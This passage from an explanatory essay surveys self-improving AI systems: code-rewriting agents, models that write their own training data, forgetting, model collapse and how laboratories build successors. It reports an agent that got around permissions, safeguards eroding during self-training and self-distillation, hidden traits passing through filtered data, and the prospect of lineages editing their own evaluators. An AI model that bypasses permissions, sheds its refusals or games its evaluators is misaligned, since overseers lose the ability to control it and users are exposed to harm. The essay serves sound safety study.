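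Restoring an earlier version works less well once a bad change has spread beyond the agent's own code. If developers have trained a model on the work of the agent that got around permissions, restoring the agent's old code won't remove that behavior from the model.

It also helps to know which change caused a problem, but this gets harder as code accumulates. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of their final agent improve its performance and which are leftovers. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had only done well by chance, never changed the agent's choice on the separate benchmarks.

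### A better agent or a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both produced better agents, but that doesn't show that either system got better at improving agents. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes part of its improver, because each agent writes its own edits, but the tests and archive rules stay the same.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a standard for showing that an improver has become better. The old and new improvers must start from the same system with equal budgets, and the new one must produce larger gains on independent tests. The standard was written for robots, but it works equally well for software.

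The Darwin Gödel Machine partly meets the standard. In a comparison run where the original agent made every change, progress soon slowed and fewer of the new agents worked, which suggests that later agents were better at making changes. But that run cost about $10,000, and the full run cost more than twice as much. Self-modification also brought no such benefit without the archive, perhaps because the system then had to keep using the latest agent, even if it was bad at making changes.

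Srikanth and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, which they call the ignition test. In three runs of 50 steps, the agent from step 47 did the rewriting. In three more runs, the engineers' agent rewrote the same starting agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40. However, the team considers three runs each too few to settle the question and says a decisive test would be too expensive.

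The result is encouraging in one way, since 47 automated steps produced an improver about as good as one that engineers had worked on for two years. But the team didn't test, in the same role, the original agent, which may have been just as good. Both averages are also close to the main run's 0.778, so there may have been little left to gain with this model and these tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that a better coder is better at improving its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption and evaluates an agent by its whole clade, or line of descendants. This evaluation covers only the descendants that the machine has had time to test.

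### How stable these lineages are

None of these lineages collapsed, but they were short. The main runs lasted 80 and 100 rounds, and a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine lasted 150. The agents inherited far fewer successive changes than there were rounds. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, is seven accepted rewrites away from the original.

Seven accepted rewrites are too few to reveal a slow decline. If each one had a 10% chance of starting a fatal breakdown, a lineage would still get through all seven 48% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would get through 93% of the time, but most lineages would still end within 100 accepted rewrites.

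Failure was common in these runs, but it did little damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded 39 of its 80 new agents, and AIDE² kept only seven of 99 proposals. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so detecting a broken agent in the first ten tasks probably cost less than $60. Microbe populations survive CRISPR's mistakes for a similar reason, since each mistake does little damage to the population.

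The successes also depended on tests that people had chosen and that the agents mostly couldn't change. A lineage that edits its own evaluator would be a harder test of stability. Srikanth and colleagues mention one such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026, whose evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. Running such a system for hundreds of accepted changes, with an outside test that it couldn't edit, could show whether errors in the evaluators build up or get corrected.

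## AI systems that change their own weights or training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrote the code around a model without changing its weights. Most of what a model knows and can do is in its weights, so a lineage that changed those could improve more. The changes would also be harder to check, because nobody can read an edit to billions of numbers the way a programmer reads an edited file.

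### From an error back to the weights

Organisms have no route from a useful change in the body back to the genes that would produce it. Neural networks have such a route, called gradient descent. It measures the network's error on an example, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

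Here *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which it changes as the weight rises, and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A simple network might have two weights, both 0.5, and multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. For inputs of 1 and 3, it outputs 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If the right answer is 3 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. The error's rate of change is −2 for the first weight and −6 for the second, which has three times the effect because its input is three times as large. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weights become 0.54 and 0.62, the output rises to 2.4 and the error falls to 0.36. More steps bring the weights closer to 0.6 and 0.8 and the output closer to 3.

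In a large network, the same calculation works backward through the layers and finds the rate for every weight at once, using only a few times as much computation as running the network.

But gradient descent reduces only the error that somebody measured. Suppose the two-weight network should also output 0 for inputs of 1 and −1. It did before training, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but after training on the first example it outputs 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The calculation of the weight changes didn't include the second example, so it couldn't account for this new error. Training on both examples together would set both weights to 0.75, which gives the right output for each.

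### A model that writes its own lessons

People usually choose the examples a model trains on. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model writes them. Their system, SEAL, works in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the statements.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
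4. For each passage, the program finds the list that produced the best copy, and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

SEAL went through two rounds of 50 passages each and tried five lists per passage. The researchers then tested it on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
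|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a small model chose training settings for solving visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before SEAL's training. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. Settings designed by people solved all eight.

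A person could have got the first gain with less work by changing the prompt. When the researchers asked the untrained model for a "long list" of statements instead of a list, it scored 49.3%, higher than the model's score after two rounds of SEAL with the shorter prompt. SEAL's training still added about three points to that.

SEAL does change part of its own improver, because the model being trained also generates the next training data, but the rest stays fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the model can supply only data and settings to an update procedure that it can't alter. The questions used to determine the reward also come from outside the model.

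Zweiger and colleagues also had the model learn one passage after another, keeping each change to its weights. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely.

### Forgetting

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and the two-weight network shows how it happens. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) by teaching a model twenty invented facts one after another, including that a certain metal melts when cooled. After the last fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if they had taught each fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, compared with 46% if they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

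Surprisingly, teaching later facts through varied examples raised the survival of an early fact from about 8% to about 46%, while teaching the early fact itself well made no clear difference. So, at least in this experiment, a lineage had to protect an ability by controlling later updates rather than by learning it thoroughly. Some forgotten facts also left traces. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it.

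*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several methods from that year that reduce forgetting. The method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a worked example, the student isn't, and training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. The weights tend to change less because the student trains on its own answers and the teacher is the same model with only slightly more information. One model trained this way learned science questions, the use of software tools and medical reasoning in turn and kept all three skills. With ordinary training, it began losing each skill as soon as it started learning the next. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the model still loses some older abilities.

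Another remedy is to keep practicing old tasks, which amounts to training the two-weight network on both examples. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, saved a frozen copy of a model before each update and used it to write questions and answers on four older kinds of task. They mixed these into the medical questions the model was learning. The largest model they tested kept 96% of its earlier correct answers on four other kinds of task that the practice material didn't cover. But when the practice material had to replace some of the new material, the model's gain on the medical questions fell from 1.17 percentage points to 0.49.

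Cho and colleagues also show that an average test score can easily hide forgetting. After one update, a model's answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of the test questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its average score hardly changed.

Even 96% may be too low over many updates. If each update kept 96% of the original correct answers that remained, and nothing restored the rest, only 13% would be left after 50 updates (0.96⁵⁰). Smaller updates can preserve more. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, a model kept 97% of its earlier correct answers at the lowest learning rate and 33% at a rate 100 times as high. At the higher rate it also got worse at the new task, much as Fisher's model predicts for large changes.

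A laboratory can avoid the problem by training each new model from fresh weights on all the old and new data, but it then has to worry about what is in the data.

### When models train on models

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that if each model trains on text written by the previous one, the rare parts of the original data disappear and the text becomes increasingly uniform, an effect called model collapse. According to Zhang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found the same year that even a tiny fraction of model-written data could stop larger training sets from improving a model.

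Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. If one text in 10,000 is about a certain disease, and a model writes 10,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor then can't write about it, so the loss is permanent. Small animal populations lose rare genes in the same way.

Collapse depends heavily on throwing the original data away. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists pairing model-written data with real data as the way to avoid collapse, citing 2024 work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and others. In Gerstgrasser's simplest mathematical model, replacing the data in every generation adds the same amount of error each time, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If each generation's data is instead added to everything before it, later generations add only 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so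 on of the first model's error, and the total never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64, times that error.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that using a verifier to discard bad output also helps, even if the verifier makes mistakes. For instance, if 70% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, about 96% of what it passes is right. A verifier can't restore rare cases that the model has stopped producing, but old data can, and keeping it takes little more than disk space.

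### Problems with answers that a computer can check

Models are poor at verifying their own work. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which models criticized and revised their answers. The gains leveled off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revised answers were often worse.

Training works much better when something other than the model determines whether an answer is right. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model invents coding problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. R-Zero trains one model to set problems and another to solve them, so that the problems get harder as the solver improves.

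Running code exposes errors much faster than natural selection does. A false belief about what a program will do is exposed as soon as the program runs, whereas a false belief about which foods are safe may be corrected only when an animal dies. But a computer can check only some of what matters. It can test whether the code gives the right output, but not whether the model should have written it.

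### Safeguards that weaken during self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained on Absolute Zero's self-made problems. All of them had become less safe by standard measures, such as how often they responded safely to harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two of the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing sites. These results show that a reliable check on one aspect of a model's behaviour does not protect the others. They don't show that self-training is especially harmful, because fine-tuning on data chosen by people can also weaken safeguards.

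Agents that only save notes have the same problem. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent record strategies from its past work without changing its weights, and its refusal rate for harmful requests dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Self-distillation reduces forgetting but can also weaken safeguards. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave models 20 harmful requests, all of which the models refused or answered safely. The teacher version of each model also saw a harmless remark, such as "Excellent," and the student version learned to match the teacher. Each updated student then became the next teacher.

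When the student trained on the teacher's answers, one model's rate of compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and another's rose from 26% to 94%. When the student trained on its own answers, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the same remark raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. Scores on mathematics and following instructions stayed about the same, so someone who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it appeared even when the extra remarks came from a simulated user who praised the model for refusing.

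The experiment was designed to find problems, and the researchers report each model at about its worst point. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the effect, but it did appear when the researchers picked harmless requests by calculating how training on each one would shift the model. A developer therefore can't tell that training data is safe just by reading it.

Losing an ability and losing a safeguard are separate failures, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends testing for each after every update. A model could in principle use Cho and colleagues' replay method to rehearse refusals as well as reading comprehension, but they didn't test that.

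### Traits that pass through data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the original experiments on this in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favor the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

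Vo and colleagues followed such a trait through ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and threw out any answer that contained a word. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, had that copy write numbers for the next, and so on. The first model mentioned owls every time they asked it to choose an animal. The next generation did 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model never did. After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its remaining strength per generation. That is slower than most inherited silencing fades in worms, even though nobody was selecting for the owl preference.

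When the researchers removed the model's usual opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the network still showed the shift toward them. A behavioral test run only without those instructions would have missed the shift.

The three lineages aren't a fair sample, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models for producing plenty of usable numbers. The effect may also depend on LoRA, a training shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it does. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect vanished in that paper's experiments when training adjusted all the weights. It's unclear whether the objection applies to the original experiments, because some of them used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works.

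A student model can pick up a trait from a teacher without seeing any text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers, which an AI judge with a hidden preference for a particular animal then scored. Training on the scores alone shifted the student toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 setups that gave valid results. The shifts were small, typically changing relative likelihoods by several percent, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, those tendencies also appeared in some students' answers.

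Filtering the training data works a little like the separation of germline and body, since it is meant to keep a model's quirks out of its successor. These experiments suggest that filtering is least effective when the two models are closely related, as successive models from one laboratory often are.

### How laboratories build successors

In late 2026, a leading laboratory's current models help build its next one. At Anthropic, they write most of the code and lead about a quarter of the research and development work. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models already create or select better training data for the next generation, and suggest that self-generated experience might make up for a shortage of good data. Models also grade outputs in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Kim and Choi count AI judges as one of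 the two methods now used for much of this stage.

People still set the goals, approve the large training runs and use tests to help decide which models to release. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

In this process each model contributes to its successor, so the lineage partly redesigns itself even though no individual model does. The process is at least partly recursive by Liu and colleagues' definition, since the models are part of the improver and each new generation replaces them. It falls well short of AISI's definition, which allows no human intervention.

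Each contribution raises different risks. Code is the easiest to control, because engineers can read it, test it and undo it. Training data is harder to control, because it can carry traits that nobody meant to include. Grading is the most delicate, because an AI judge helps shape its successor, which may become the next judge. A laboratory could better judge how close it is to a lineage of models that edits its own evaluator by tracking the share of grading its models do, and how often people check it, than by tracking the share of code they write.
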